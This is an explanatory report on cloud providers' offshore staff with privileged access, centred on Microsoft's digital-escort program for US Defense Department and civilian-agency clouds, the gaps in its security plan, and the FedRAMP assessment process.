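# Offshore engineers and support staff with privileged access to cloud infrastructure

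## Who can reach inside a cloud, and why do many of them work in other countries?

A cloud provider owns data centers and rents their computing power and storage to customers over the internet. Companies, hospitals and governments that move to a cloud no longer run their own machines, but they accept that the provider's staff can reach the systems that hold their data. Some of those staff have privileged access, meaning they can inspect, change or control a system in ways an ordinary user cannot. Many are offshore staff, employees or contractors who work in a different country from the government or customer that relies on the system.

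The arrangement drew little public notice until July 2025, when the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain US Defense Department clouds by passing instructions to screened Americans called digital escorts. According to its annual report, Microsoft employed about 223,000 people full time on June 30, 2026, 102,000 of them outside the United States. About 89,000 worked in operations, which includes product support and data centers but also consulting and manufacturing, and another 77,000 worked in product research and development. These totals give a rough idea of the size of the workforce behind a large cloud, but they leave out contractors and include many people who will never touch a customer's system.

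### A fault at 2:48 in the morning

At 2:48 a.m. in Virginia on October 20, 2025, a database service called DynamoDB stopped accepting new connections. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs DynamoDB for its customers and also builds many of its own services on it, so the failure spread quickly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault lay in the software that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program draws up plans listing the working addresses, and three copies of a second program publish them. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that plan and left the directory entry empty. The automation could not repair the entry, so a person had to fix it manually.

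An on-call engineer is usually the first person to learn of such a fault, when monitoring software detects errors and alerts their phone. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. An on-call engineer can generally see alarms, logs and performance figures for the whole service, and can restart machines, redirect traffic or undo a recent update. AWS's engineers identified DNS as the source by 3:38 a.m. Virginia time and restored the records by 5:25.

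Customers who call for help reach first-line support. A support agent sees the customer's description of the problem and any files the customer sends, but can typically change very little in the service itself. The agent's job is to match the complaint to a known problem or pass it on. (During the DynamoDB outage, a side effect of the fault kept customers from opening support cases for almost three hours.) According to Microsoft's documentation on the EU Data Boundary, the company's commitment to store European customers' data in Europe, a support engineer who cannot resolve a case may escalate it to the product team. The case description and the steps for reproducing the fault may then end up in data centers outside the boundary.

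The author of the code works on the product team. In the DynamoDB case, this engineer would know that the publishing program checked a plan's age only once, before it began, and could judge what would happen if an operator edited the record by hand. Such an engineer can read the source code, interpret raw diagnostics that a support agent could not, supply the command that fixes the immediate problem and write the permanent fix. After the outage, AWS switched off both DNS programs worldwide until its engineers could correct the flaw.

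AWS's account of that night included no repair at the rack. Other faults do need remote hands, the technicians who do physical work in a data center, such as swapping drives or cables, for someone who is not there. These technicians may be able to unplug a machine even if they have no account on any of its software. In 2023 a power sag knocked out the cooling for two of Microsoft's data halls near Sydney at night, when the company had three people on site. Microsoft admitted that three were too few to restart the chillers in time, Data Center Dynamics reported. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reported that so many storage machines shut down or suffered burnt components that large customers, including Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, lost service completely.

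### Four kinds of access

"Access to the cloud" can mean reading logs, running commands, shipping code or touching the hardware. A person may have one of these kinds of access without the others.

The mildest form of access is reading logs and diagnostics, the records that machines keep of what they have done and where they failed. Providers can remove much of the personal information from these records. According to Microsoft's *What is the EU Data Boundary?*, engineers can use logs with disguised identifiers to count how many users a fault has affected in each region without learning who those users are. This protects individuals but does less to protect the system, since logs that help an engineer find a weak point could also help an attacker.

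Running commands is a larger power. Engineers do it through the management plane, the systems, separate from customers' workloads, that a provider uses to configure, monitor and repair its machines. One command can apply to a single server or a whole class of them, so a mistake can stop customers' work even if nobody opens their files. In February 2026, for example, a Microsoft policy change mistakenly blocked public read access to some of the company's own storage accounts, which held software packages that customers' virtual machines download. Singal reported in *Network World* that customers in several regions could not deploy or scale virtual machines, and that the disruption lasted more than ten hours.

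Providers guard commands that would let an engineer read a customer's data more closely than other commands. Microsoft states that its staff have no access to customer data by default. When automated tools cannot make a repair, the company grants just-in-time access, which is privileged access for one task and a short time.

An engineer who ships code needs no such permission, and outsiders tend to overlook this route. The engineer writes a change on an office computer, and a colleague reviews it. Automated systems then test and package the change, and a deployment system installs it on the provider's machines, usually a few regions at a time. The new code runs with whatever rights the service has, so it can read customers' files if the service can. The engineer never logs in to the customer's system, so will not appear in its login records, and may not have an account on it.

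Two accidents show how widely a fault in a cloud provider's code can spread. In an incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google said that on May 29, 2025 it had added a feature to a system that checks customers' quotas. The company released it region by region as a precaution, but nothing in the rollout triggered the faulty code. Two weeks later, someone made a policy change that contained blank fields. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, which triggered the faulty code and caused an outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes another incident, which began on September 30, 2026, when a wave of routine updates hit a shared control service that an earlier code change had slowed. Networking services faltered in 33 regions, from Chile to Norway. Monitoring caught the first symptoms within 13 minutes, but engineers needed about three more hours to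 connect them with the earlier change.

The two accidents show how far a change can reach, and that the safeguards against a harmful one are review and testing rather than restrictions on logins. They don't show that a malicious change would pass review as easily, because both were honest mistakes, and reviewers look for some kinds of trouble and miss others.

The last kind of access is physical. Someone at the rack can remove a drive, move a cable or attach a device, though encryption limits what they can read from a stolen drive. Even well-meant work can have effects far from the machine. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) discusses how the repair of one optical network device contributed to a disruption of around five hours in Microsoft's West US region.

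All four kinds exist on a GPU cloud, a provider that rents out large clusters of AI chips. Its technicians spend much of their time on failing hardware. AI developers are among the main customers. Their most valuable property there is the model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### Why the work crosses borders

When DynamoDB failed, it was 2:48 a.m. in Virginia, 7:48 a.m. in Dublin and just past noon in Hyderabad. Google calculates that a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so engineers have to react within minutes at any hour. Where there is enough work to justify it, Google splits a team between two sites so that on-call duty can "follow the sun". It cites the harm that night shifts do to health, and suggests a minimum of six engineers at each of two sites, compared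 with eight for a team at a single site.

This is less settled than providers' documents suggest. Google acknowledges that split teams find communication and coordination harder. *Don't follow the sun*, an essay by an engineering leader who ran such a rotation at Uber for several years, calls the model "an evolutionary dead end" that appears to work but never quite does. The need for round-the-clock cover explains why a provider wants staff in several time zones, but not why any of them should be in China, since staff in Sydney or Dublin could also cover the American night.

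Skills and history explain more about why this work is done in other countries. ProPublica describes Microsoft as relying on a global workforce with significant operations in India, China and the European Union. Where a company has built a product team, it also has the people who understand that product, and they end up handling its difficult faults. In the October 2025 outage, after the DNS repair, a backlog overwhelmed the system that manages AWS's physical servers. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from that state, so its engineers tried several remedies before they found that limiting new work and restarting selected machines fixed it, which a support agent following a script could not have done. Microsoft makes a similar argument about its threat analysts, some of whom have expertise in attackers from a particular region that the company says it cannot simply reproduce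 elsewhere.

Access to engineers is also part of why Microsoft has stayed in China. The country supplied just 1.5% of its revenue, according to a figure the company gave in 2024, and Microsoft considered leaving in 2023. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the decision who said that the company wanted to keep its access to Chinese engineers and had a profitable business serving Chinese firms abroad. Even so, at least 15 of Microsoft's branch offices and joint ventures in China have closed in five years. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of mainland cloud jobs* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company was cutting an estimated 200 to 400 jobs at Azure, its cloud unit, in Beijing and Shanghai, as the US and China tightened their data rules.

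Pay must also affect where a company puts a large support operation, since a software engineer in Hyderabad costs an employer much less than one in Seattle. It is hard to say how much pay matters, because headcounts by region don't measure what a provider saves.

Microsoft runs data centers in the Americas, Asia Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, partly to be near customers, and each one needs technicians on site to maintain equipment such as chillers. A technician in Sydney is local to an Australian bank but offshore to an American company that rents the same machines.

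### Location, citizenship, employer and jurisdiction

"A Chinese engineer" can mean someone who works in China, has a Chinese passport, is employed by a Chinese company or can be compelled by the Chinese authorities. People arguing about offshore support often treat these as a single fact. They often do apply to the same person, but rules go wrong when only some of them do.

In 2024, Microsoft asked some of its employees in China to consider relocating. Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* puts their number at about 700 to 800, mostly engineers of Chinese nationality, with the United States, Ireland and Australia among the destinations. If a Chinese engineer moved to Dublin and kept the same citizenship, a ban on support from China would no longer apply to that engineer, but a ban on Chinese citizens still would. The citizenship ban would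 not apply to an American working in Shanghai, even though the local police are as close to that person as to any colleague in the office.

The Defense Department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, according to ProPublica. This requirement concerns legal status, so a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States meets it. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which contains the rules that the department's IT agency, DISA, writes for cloud companies, puts personnel requirements under a separate heading from legal jurisdiction and location.

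Many of the location and citizenship rules are meant to limit legal exposure to foreign governments. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to "meaningfully resist a direct request from security forces or law enforcement". The exposure can therefore come through the employer as well as the engineer. This is also true under the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad. A US order to Microsoft can reach data on a server in Dublin even if the engineer who maintains it is an Irish citizen with no personal tie to the United States.

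Cloud providers also do not always employ these workers directly. Microsoft publishes separate lists of the places from which its own employees and its contract staff may need limited remote access to customer or personal data. In a 2024 version, the employee list includes more than 100 countries and territories, and the contract staff list includes 57. China and India are on both. Microsoft applies background checks and access controls to both groups, but contract staff also answer to another company, which may be subject to another country's law.

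People also confuse where data is stored with where it can be accessed from. When Police Scotland asked Microsoft where its data would go, the company replied with links to its online documentation. Those pages suggested transfers to up to 34 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hides key data flow information in plain sight*. Owen Sayers, an independent security consultant, searched the rest of the documentation and counted 105 countries from which staff or contractors could access the data remotely. Microsoft did not contest that figure. Sayers considers allowing access from a country the same as sending data there. Microsoft stresses that the data stays in its European data centers while it is accessed, but acknowledges that European privacy law counts access from outside as a transfer.

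## How did Microsoft's digital escorts work?

The Defense Department classifies the data it keeps in commercial clouds by Impact Level, using Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA's January 2025 Security Requirements Guide (SRG) sets nationality rules for a provider's staff based on these levels. Level 2 covers public information and has no nationality restriction. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data, and only "US persons" may have access to the data or the systems that hold it. This legal category includes US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents. Level 6 covers secret data and requires US citizenship. DISA also sets a minimum background investigation for each level. The government numbers these investigations in tiers, and a higher tier generally means a deeper check.

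| Impact Level | Who may have access | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Anyone | Tier 1 |
| 4 | US citizens, nationals and persons | Tier 2 |
| 5 | US citizens, nationals and persons | Tier 2 without access to customer data, Tier 4 with it; Tier 3 for some national security posts |
| 6 | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 where misconduct could do government-wide or worldwide harm |

DISA has since revised the guide. *What Is Azure Government Cloud?*, an overview by the vendor Knox Systems, cites a June 2026 version and gives the same nationality limits for Levels 2 and 4.

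The 2025 guide does provide for supervision. When a Level 5 provider uses just-in-time access and its staff can reach customer data, the supervising administrator needs a Tier 4 investigation and the subordinate needs a Tier 2. Both must still meet the nationality rule. The guide's personnel section mentions escorts only for physical entry, such as by janitors who work in server rooms and have no account on the machines.

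Restricted government offices commonly escort repair staff, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards, has a rule for it. The rule, as reproduced in *NIST SP 800-53* from the defense industry group ND-ISAC, requires supervisors to have "technical competence" as well as authorization. FedRAMP, the US government program that assesses commercial clouds for federal use, has a related control requiring anyone who escorts uncleared or non-citizen maintenance staff to be "technically qualified". The SRG cites the NIST rule. But DISA exempts commercial providers at Levels 2 to 5 from the Defense Department's own standards for the experience, training and certification of cyber staff, because it judged that changing how these companies hire and train would be too complex. Assessors look at the provider's training program instead, so the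 provider largely set its own standard for an escort's competence.

Whether the escort program broke the nationality rule depends on what "access" means. Microsoft's program depended on a narrow reading, in which only the person logged in has access. An engineer in China who wrote a command for an American to run had no account on the system. But DISA says its primary concern includes staff whose responsibilities "can affect the security" of the technology, as well as those who can get at the data. An engineer who decides what runs on a server fits that description.

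That reading also fits Microsoft's public assurances. *Raising the Bar* (2016) announced that the company was screening all its "operators" to the Defense Department's standard. According to its current documentation, Microsoft verifies the citizenship of every employee with physical or logical access to US government environments. Both statements can be accurate while engineers abroad direct the work, as long as Microsoft doesn't count those engineers as operators or their work as logical access.

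### One session, step by step

*A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Renee Dudley and Doris Burke, 2025), the ProPublica investigation that made the program public, describes the routine based on accounts from escorts and former Microsoft staff. When an engineer in China or another country outside the United States needed to repair something in the Defense Department's cloud, the engineer had no permission to log in and instead filed a ticket requesting the work. Microsoft told ProPublica that an internal review process called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe.

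An escort in the United States took the ticket and met the engineer in a Microsoft Teams chat, according to an escort whose account ProPublica retold on its podcast *Paper Trail* in July 2026. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall, installing an update to fix a bug or looking through logs for the cause of a fault. The engineer then wrote the commands and sent them to the escort, who pasted them into the government's cloud and ran them. Troubleshooting often takes several rounds of this, because the result of one command determines the next.

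An escort who suspected something malicious would end the session and file an incident report. Otherwise the session ended when the job was done, leaving the ticket and the audit log, which is the system's own record of activity. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the model, told ProPublica that escorting provides "a recording and a witness" but does not stop foreign developers from doing bad things.

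Microsoft's patents, which Burke found by searching the US patent database for "Microsoft" and "escort", describe a more direct kind of session. *Incident management to maintain control of restricted data in cloud computing environments*, filed in November 2015, describes a session in which the escort and the engineer see the same screen and can both use the mouse and keyboard. The session runs on the escort's credentials, so the engineer works with the escort's privileges while the escort watches and can cut the connection. If Microsoft ran sessions this way, engineers abroad were typing into the government's cloud. But a patent is poor evidence of daily practice, and the escort who spoke to ProPublica described copying and pasting.

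The same document ranks escorting and its alternatives by data security. It ranks automated repair safest, along with remote operations that an engineer selects from a menu and a screened operator approves where necessary, because the engineer never enters the live system. Just-in-time access comes next. Escort sessions "likely provide the lowest level of data security", since the engineer gets the escort's level of access and may glimpse restricted data before the escort can react. The claims Microsoft eventually won in this patent concern just-in-time access, and escorting appears only in the description, as one of several options.

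By 2019 Microsoft was trying to improve the method. Its *Access management system with an escort-admin session engine*, a patent filed that June, criticizes existing practice. An outside engineer would email an escort to ask for access, and the escort would usually grant it because they had a working relationship. The engineer then had the same rights as the escort, which were probably more than the job needed. The team responsible for the software had no say. Microsoft also complained that "compliance requirements are not being met", without naming the requirements. Patent applicants have a reason to criticize existing methods, but these complaints are specific.

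In the improved design, the engineer requests access to one particular resource, such as the software that manages a group of servers. A program checks the request against a policy written by the team that runs the resource. If the policy permits the access, the program finds an escort and opens a session with only the rights the policy allows. The engineer joins by sharing the escort's remote desktop. When the engineer finishes, the program withdraws access from both of them. This design limits the damage a bad command could do, but it doesn't help the escort recognize one.

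Escort sessions were also frequent. At Insight Global, a staffing firm that supplied escorts, a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers and developers in China, according to an escort who worked there. In *How Microsoft Vaporized a Trillion Dollars, Pt. 3*, a former Azure engineer who writes as isolveproblems blames the quality of the software. Azure's designers intended it to run without anyone touching the servers, he writes, but Microsoft released it too early, and crashes and leaks of memory and other resources made manual repair a daily practice well beyond the government clouds. This is the view of one critic, who fell out with his managers over these problems, but it fits the patent Microsoft filed in 2015, which ranks an escort session as the least secure way to deal with a fault that automation could not fix.

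### What an escort could see in fix_servers.sh

Erickson told ProPublica that if someone ran a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". A script is a file of commands that a computer runs in order, and its author can give it any name. In a 200-line script, for example, most lines could restart stalled servers while two created an administrator account for an outsider. The servers would recover, the alarm would clear, and the escort would see the result described in the ticket.

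An escort could read the file first, and one who knew scripting reasonably well would probably notice a plain command to create an account. One wrong address in a long list of addresses that a firewall should let through is much harder to notice, because the escort would have to know which addresses belong there. A software update is harder still to check, since it usually arrives in a form that people cannot read. The Insight Global escort worried in particular about an update that would let an outsider into the network.

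Erickson described the escorts as "somewhat technically proficient" and said they were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information. An attentive escort can do that without understanding the repair, by noticing when a customer's file appears on the screen or when the engineer asks to open a folder unrelated to the ticket. NIST's rule for on-site maintenance similarly aimed to deny uncleared people "visual and electronic access" to sensitive information. A hidden command gets around this supervision because it can copy data to another machine without displaying any of it.

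Part of the difficulty is inherent in using escorts. Erickson said that when the underlying cloud services fail, only the people who work on them know how to fix them. An escort who knew enough to judge every such fix would have made the engineer largely unnecessary. But checking a repair is often easier than devising one, so a skilled escort who could not have found the fault might still ask why a script meant to restart servers opens a connection to the internet. The protection an escort gave therefore depended a good deal on whom Microsoft and its contractors hired.

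### Who the escorts were

Insight Global advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour, or about $37,000 to $58,000 a year for full-time work. The main requirement was a valid "secret" clearance from the Defense Department, and most of the technical skills listed were only "nice to have". Burke searched LinkedIn for people who had worked at Insight Global or listed digital escorting in their profiles, and found more than 100. Most had recently left the military and already held a clearance, which saves the next employer time. She and Dudley also found escorts at a second firm, ASM Research, owned by the consulting company Accenture.

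The current escort at Insight Global told Dudley and Burke that people got the job "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The escort thought the training fell far short of closing the skills gap, and that experience helped little because the tasks varied so much. If "hundreds" of interactions a month means 200 to 1,000, each member of a team of 50 would handle about 4 to 20 a month. An escort who sees a firewall change one week and a storage fault the next has few chances to learn what either normally looks like.

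Insight Global disputes this account. It says that it evaluates candidates' technical abilities in interviews, provides training, and regards a clearance as only one part of a person's suitability. Microsoft says that its contracts set out various technical tasks it expects escorts to perform, and that it trains them in protecting sensitive data and in the specific commands they use. The dispute is partly about what "technical" means. Someone who can open a session, paste a command and recognize a password file may still be unable to tell whether a change to a storage system is safe. The public record contains no test of whether escorts could catch a harmful command, such as one in which engineers slipped harmless fakes into sessions. Without such a test, the best evidence is the advertisement and the testimony of people who did the work or designed it, and most of it supports the account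 that Insight Global disputes.

### Cheaper than hiring Americans

The program grew out of Microsoft's effort to win government customers in the early years of the cloud. FedRAMP began in 2011 and required companies to show how they would screen staff who worked with sensitive federal data. Microsoft sent Indy Crowley, a senior program manager, to reassure officials about its foreign engineers. Crowley told ProPublica that when he asked a FedRAMP official where the code in products from other vendors such as IBM came from, the official could not be sure that only US citizens had written it. He argued that officials should treat the cloud the same way.

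That argument has some merit, since code from foreign engineers can reach government systems without an escort. Under the patent that Microsoft filed in 2015, a screened operator must approve each release before it goes into a restricted cloud, but the operator reads a description written by the engineers who submit the release. Crowley's comparison fits escorted sessions less well, because a command in an escorted session goes straight into one live system. A release goes through the usual review and testing, and it often reaches many customers, any of whom might notice something wrong.

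The Defense Department pressed hardest, asking Crowley who would be "behind the curtain" and suggesting that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley said this was a nonstarter because the extra labor would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, told ProPublica that he had worked on the idea from the beginning and that it let the company "go to market faster". Both men describe a commercial compromise, and neither claims that it was the most secure option.

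Some colleagues objected before the program began. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed it as too risky, and that Crowley and Tom Keane, then the vice president in charge of Azure, dismissed the concern. Crowley said he did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica. Keane and Nair, two of the program's leading supporters, are among the named inventors on the patent that Microsoft filed in 2015, which ranks escorting as the least secure method.

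Microsoft began using escorts around June 2016, when it announced that FedRAMP had authorized it to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It hired the first of them through contacts at the defense company Lockheed Martin. A project manager on that contract told ProPublica they had warned Microsoft that the pay was too low to attract people with the "right eyes" for the work. The current Insight Global escort reported raising the skills gap with Microsoft over several years, most recently in April 2025, and with Insight Global's lawyers. Microsoft thanked the escort each time, and Insight Global said it would consider the matter. Neither company answered ProPublica's questions about this account.

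### What an audit log shows afterwards

Microsoft's main defense is that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that trained and cleared Americans provided the direct support. A DISA spokesman at first could not find anyone who knew of the program, but the agency later described it in similar terms. It said the Defense Department used escorts in "select unclassified environments" for difficult problems, and that the experts advised authorized administrators, who performed the tasks. ProPublica reported that department officials later distinguished between "view-only" and "hands-on" work.

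The defense has substance, because an engineer without an account cannot explore the system alone or log back in later, and every action needs a second person, who risks losing a security clearance. A screened American engineer with just-in-time access may work unobserved. Microsoft says it assumes that anyone with access to live systems could be a risk, whatever their location or role, and that it uses automated code reviews to catch new vulnerabilities. In its statement, Microsoft does not specify whether those reviews covered scripts that engineers sent during a session.

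"No direct access" is therefore accurate in that the engineers had no accounts of their own and, if sessions ran by copy and paste, did not type into the system themselves, but it poorly describes who controlled the system. The escort supplied the login, while the engineer decided what to do. An escort who could not evaluate a command added little to that decision.

Nair put more weight on the records. He told ProPublica that escorts complete training for their role before they touch a live system, and that audit logs and other safeguards could reveal a problem to the company or its government customers. He thought the controls were strict enough that "residual risk is minimal". For the 200-line script, a good audit log would show when it ran, on which server and from which account. If the system kept a copy of the script, an investigator could read every line. Someone who checked an hour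 later could delete the outsider's account and look for whatever else the outsider had touched.

Reviewing the log afterward works if the harm takes time to develop. If the script had copied a database to a machine outside the government's control or wiped the servers, an investigator could have used the log to work out what had happened, but nobody could have got the copied data back or prevented the outage. The Insight Global escort said a malicious update would "absolutely" get caught, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage.

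Someone also has to notice the entry. Automated alerts flag unusual activity, but in an escorted session that activity comes with an explanation. For example, a firewall change might trigger an alert even though the ticket requested it. The reviewer who receives the alert then has to judge whether the change is safe, as the escort did, but with more time and possibly more skill.

The log may not show who wrote a command either. Microsoft's 2019 patent filing describes a system whose audit trail can record the escort as the one with direct access, and can also show that the session's rights came from an approval for the engineer. Under the older practice of arranging access by email, investigators might have had to match the log with messages or a recording to learn who wrote a command. The ticket would help if someone had filled it in accurately.

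Logs may also not go back far enough. The former Azure engineer isolveproblems describes an update that left two programs on Azure's servers endlessly recording errors about each other. The log files had a fixed size and overwrote their oldest entries, so they soon held only about two hours of history instead of the usual two or three days. These were the servers' working logs, and the audit records Nair had in mind may well have been stored elsewhere for longer. Still, the incident shows that a fault, whether accidental or deliberate, can erase part of the evidence an investigator would want to compare with the audit trail.

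Nair's claim holds up reasonably well for careless mistakes and snooping, since people who expect to keep their jobs will be more careful in a recorded session. The risk from a skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service was probably more than minimal, because that person may not care much about being discovered a week later. There is no public evidence that anyone used an escort session for a foreign intelligence service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that investigated Chinese hackers' theft of about 60,000 US government emails from Microsoft's systems in 2023, did not mention escorts in its report. Two former members told ProPublica that they did not recall the board ever discussing them. The Pentagon later looked into whether Microsoft's engineers in China had compromised national security, but told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether it had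 found anything. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since the main complaint about the program is that the escorts could not recognize an attack.

### The same arrangement at civilian agencies

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's clouds within days of the first report. Later that month, ProPublica reported that the company had also used them for years in the Government Community Cloud (GCC), a separate service for civilian agencies and other public bodies. Its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it to support criminal and civil investigations and litigation. Microsoft confirmed that US-based escorts had supervised the foreign engineers in the GCC much as they had in the Defense Department's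 clouds.

The data in GCC is sensitive, though less so than the Defense Department's. FedRAMP has approved the service for information whose loss would have "serious" adverse effects, one step below the "severe or catastrophic" effects that define the most sensitive unclassified data. Rex Booth, a former federal cybersecurity official, told ProPublica that even unclassified data can reveal a lot now that AI can analyze large amounts of it quickly. The files of an antitrust investigation, for example, could be valuable to a company under investigation or its foreign competitors.

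DISA's nationality limits apply to Defense Department data, not to civilian agencies. In its guidance, FedRAMP asks providers to document nationality requirements for maintenance staff "or lack of" them, which suggests that there is no general ban on foreign staff. A civilian agency that wanted only Americans to work on its systems would have had to rely on its own contract or on what Microsoft told it.

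Microsoft's marketing gave such an agency reason to feel secure. According to a post on the company's community site, some government customers need "screened US Persons" to support their service, and the main workloads in GCC had such support. In a reply on the same site about its more restricted government clouds, Microsoft said that foreign nationals might help with a case that needed no access to the environment, such as a printing problem in Word. Few readers of either statement would have concluded that an engineer in China might be writing commands for an escort to run on the servers.

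Microsoft said it was taking steps for GCC similar to those for the Defense Department, and would spend a month reviewing whether it needed to do more. It declined to say what the steps were. After its announcement about the Defense Department's clouds, it had also declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts.

Amazon Web Services and Google declined to comment on the record for ProPublica's first report, and Oracle did not respond. All three responded for its report on GCC. Amazon Web Services said it "does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts", and Oracle said it uses no Chinese support for federal customers. Neither statement rules out staff in India or Ireland. Google went further, saying it had no digital escort program and that the people who support its sensitive government systems meet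 the government's requirements for location, citizenship and clearance.

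## Why did the government not know, and what has it changed?

Microsoft says it disclosed its escort program to the Defense Department and that the department approved it. Top Pentagon officials say they were unaware of the program until ProPublica's report in July 2025. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft's disclosure was a few paragraphs that did not mention foreign engineers. Those paragraphs were in a System Security Plan, the document in which a provider tells government reviewers how it protects a system.

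### What Microsoft left out of its security plan

ProPublica obtained a copy of the plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA, dated February 28, 2025. Microsoft discusses escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, under the heading "Escorted Access". It distinguishes people who have passed the background screening for Azure Government, its cloud for government customers, from those who have not. Microsoft says that when "non-screened personnel" request access, a screened operator escorts them.

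This describes the procedure accurately. But Microsoft did not mention in the plan that the unscreened people included foreign citizens working abroad, that it had operations in China, or that an escort could be a contractor from a staffing firm. A DISA reviewer who read the passage might well have pictured an American engineer near Seattle whose background check was still pending. The department's own rules made that reading more natural, because they allow only US persons to have access at the levels for sensitive data.

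DISA reviewed and accepted the plan, and people familiar with the review told ProPublica that senior DISA officials took part. DISA declined to comment, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense did not respond when ProPublica asked whether anyone at DISA had understood that engineers in China would be supporting the department's cloud. Microsoft had previously said that its security documents had contained similar wording for years, so the 2025 reviewers probably approved language that their predecessors had already approved.

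John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, had not heard of digital escorts either. He called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor", and said that Microsoft should admit it was wrong. Asking where the unscreened staff worked would probably have exposed the arrangement, but Microsoft's wording gave reviewers no reason to ask.

The department had pressed Microsoft about its foreign engineers when the company was first selling its cloud to the government. Whatever officials learned then seems not to have reached the people who later reviewed the paperwork.

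Independent security experts might have asked about foreign staff, but they could not read the passage in the security plan because the Defense Department treats the contents of such plans as proprietary.

### An assessor on the provider's payroll

FedRAMP and the Defense Department rely on outside firms, called third-party assessment organizations, to evaluate whether a cloud meets the government's security requirements. The cloud provider chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft hired Kratos for its first FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations and for the annual assessments that followed.

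Microsoft told ProPublica it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that the unscreened staff could include foreign workers. The firm said its job is to determine "if security controls are documented accurately", and did not say whether Microsoft's plan met that standard. An assessor could apply this standard carefully and still pass the section on escorts, because what Microsoft wrote there was correct but incomplete.

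A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several authorizations told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos "vehemently denies" that its services are pay for play, and points out that an independent nonprofit group accredits and audits it for impartiality and competence. A former official at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, compared the system to a restaurant that hires its own health inspector. The GSA says professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations have no inherent conflict of interest.

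Assessors have a motive to be lenient because their clients pay them, but ProPublica did not find that Kratos knew about the engineers in China and kept quiet. Assessors also depend on their clients for information. If a client demonstrates a session in which one American escorts another, the assessor learns how the procedure works but not who normally uses it.

Prosecutors have alleged a much cruder deception in a case that does not involve Microsoft. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. It accuses her of hiding a cloud product's deficiencies from outside assessors and telling others to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention. When ProPublica described the case in March 2026, there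 was no public indication of a similar case against Microsoft.

### Five years of questions about GCC High

Reviewers might catch an omission like the one in the security plan if they could check what a provider tells them. FedRAMP had difficulty doing this when it reviewed Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), Microsoft's office software suite for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. ProPublica reported that in 2020 FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where it is encrypted on the way. Microsoft said this was too difficult to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where on the route data is encrypted and decrypted.

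The reviewers spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 detailed technical sessions with Microsoft. In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director ended the review, writing that his team still lacked "visibility into the security gaps". A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the product's many services, email and Teams. That team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

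FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. Agencies may use a product while FedRAMP is reviewing it, and several already depended on GCC High by then. The reviewers concluded that refusing authorization would disrupt those agencies and that approving the product with conditions was better. FedRAMP attached a report warning of unknown risks.

Microsoft blames FedRAMP for much of the delay. John Bergin, its main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for how to draw the diagrams. Former reviewers replied that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail, and that they had given Microsoft a template. The lack of a standard may explain a bad first attempt, but it is a weak explanation for three years of bad attempts. Microsoft also says it never received the team's critical findings.

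Paid assessors also struggled to get information from Microsoft, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer. The reviewer said that both Kratos and an earlier assessor, Coalfire, privately told the program in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report such problems in confidence if they would not raise them with the client paying them. Kratos disputes the reviewer's account, saying that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder and placed the firm on a corrective action plan, which can lead to a loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training.

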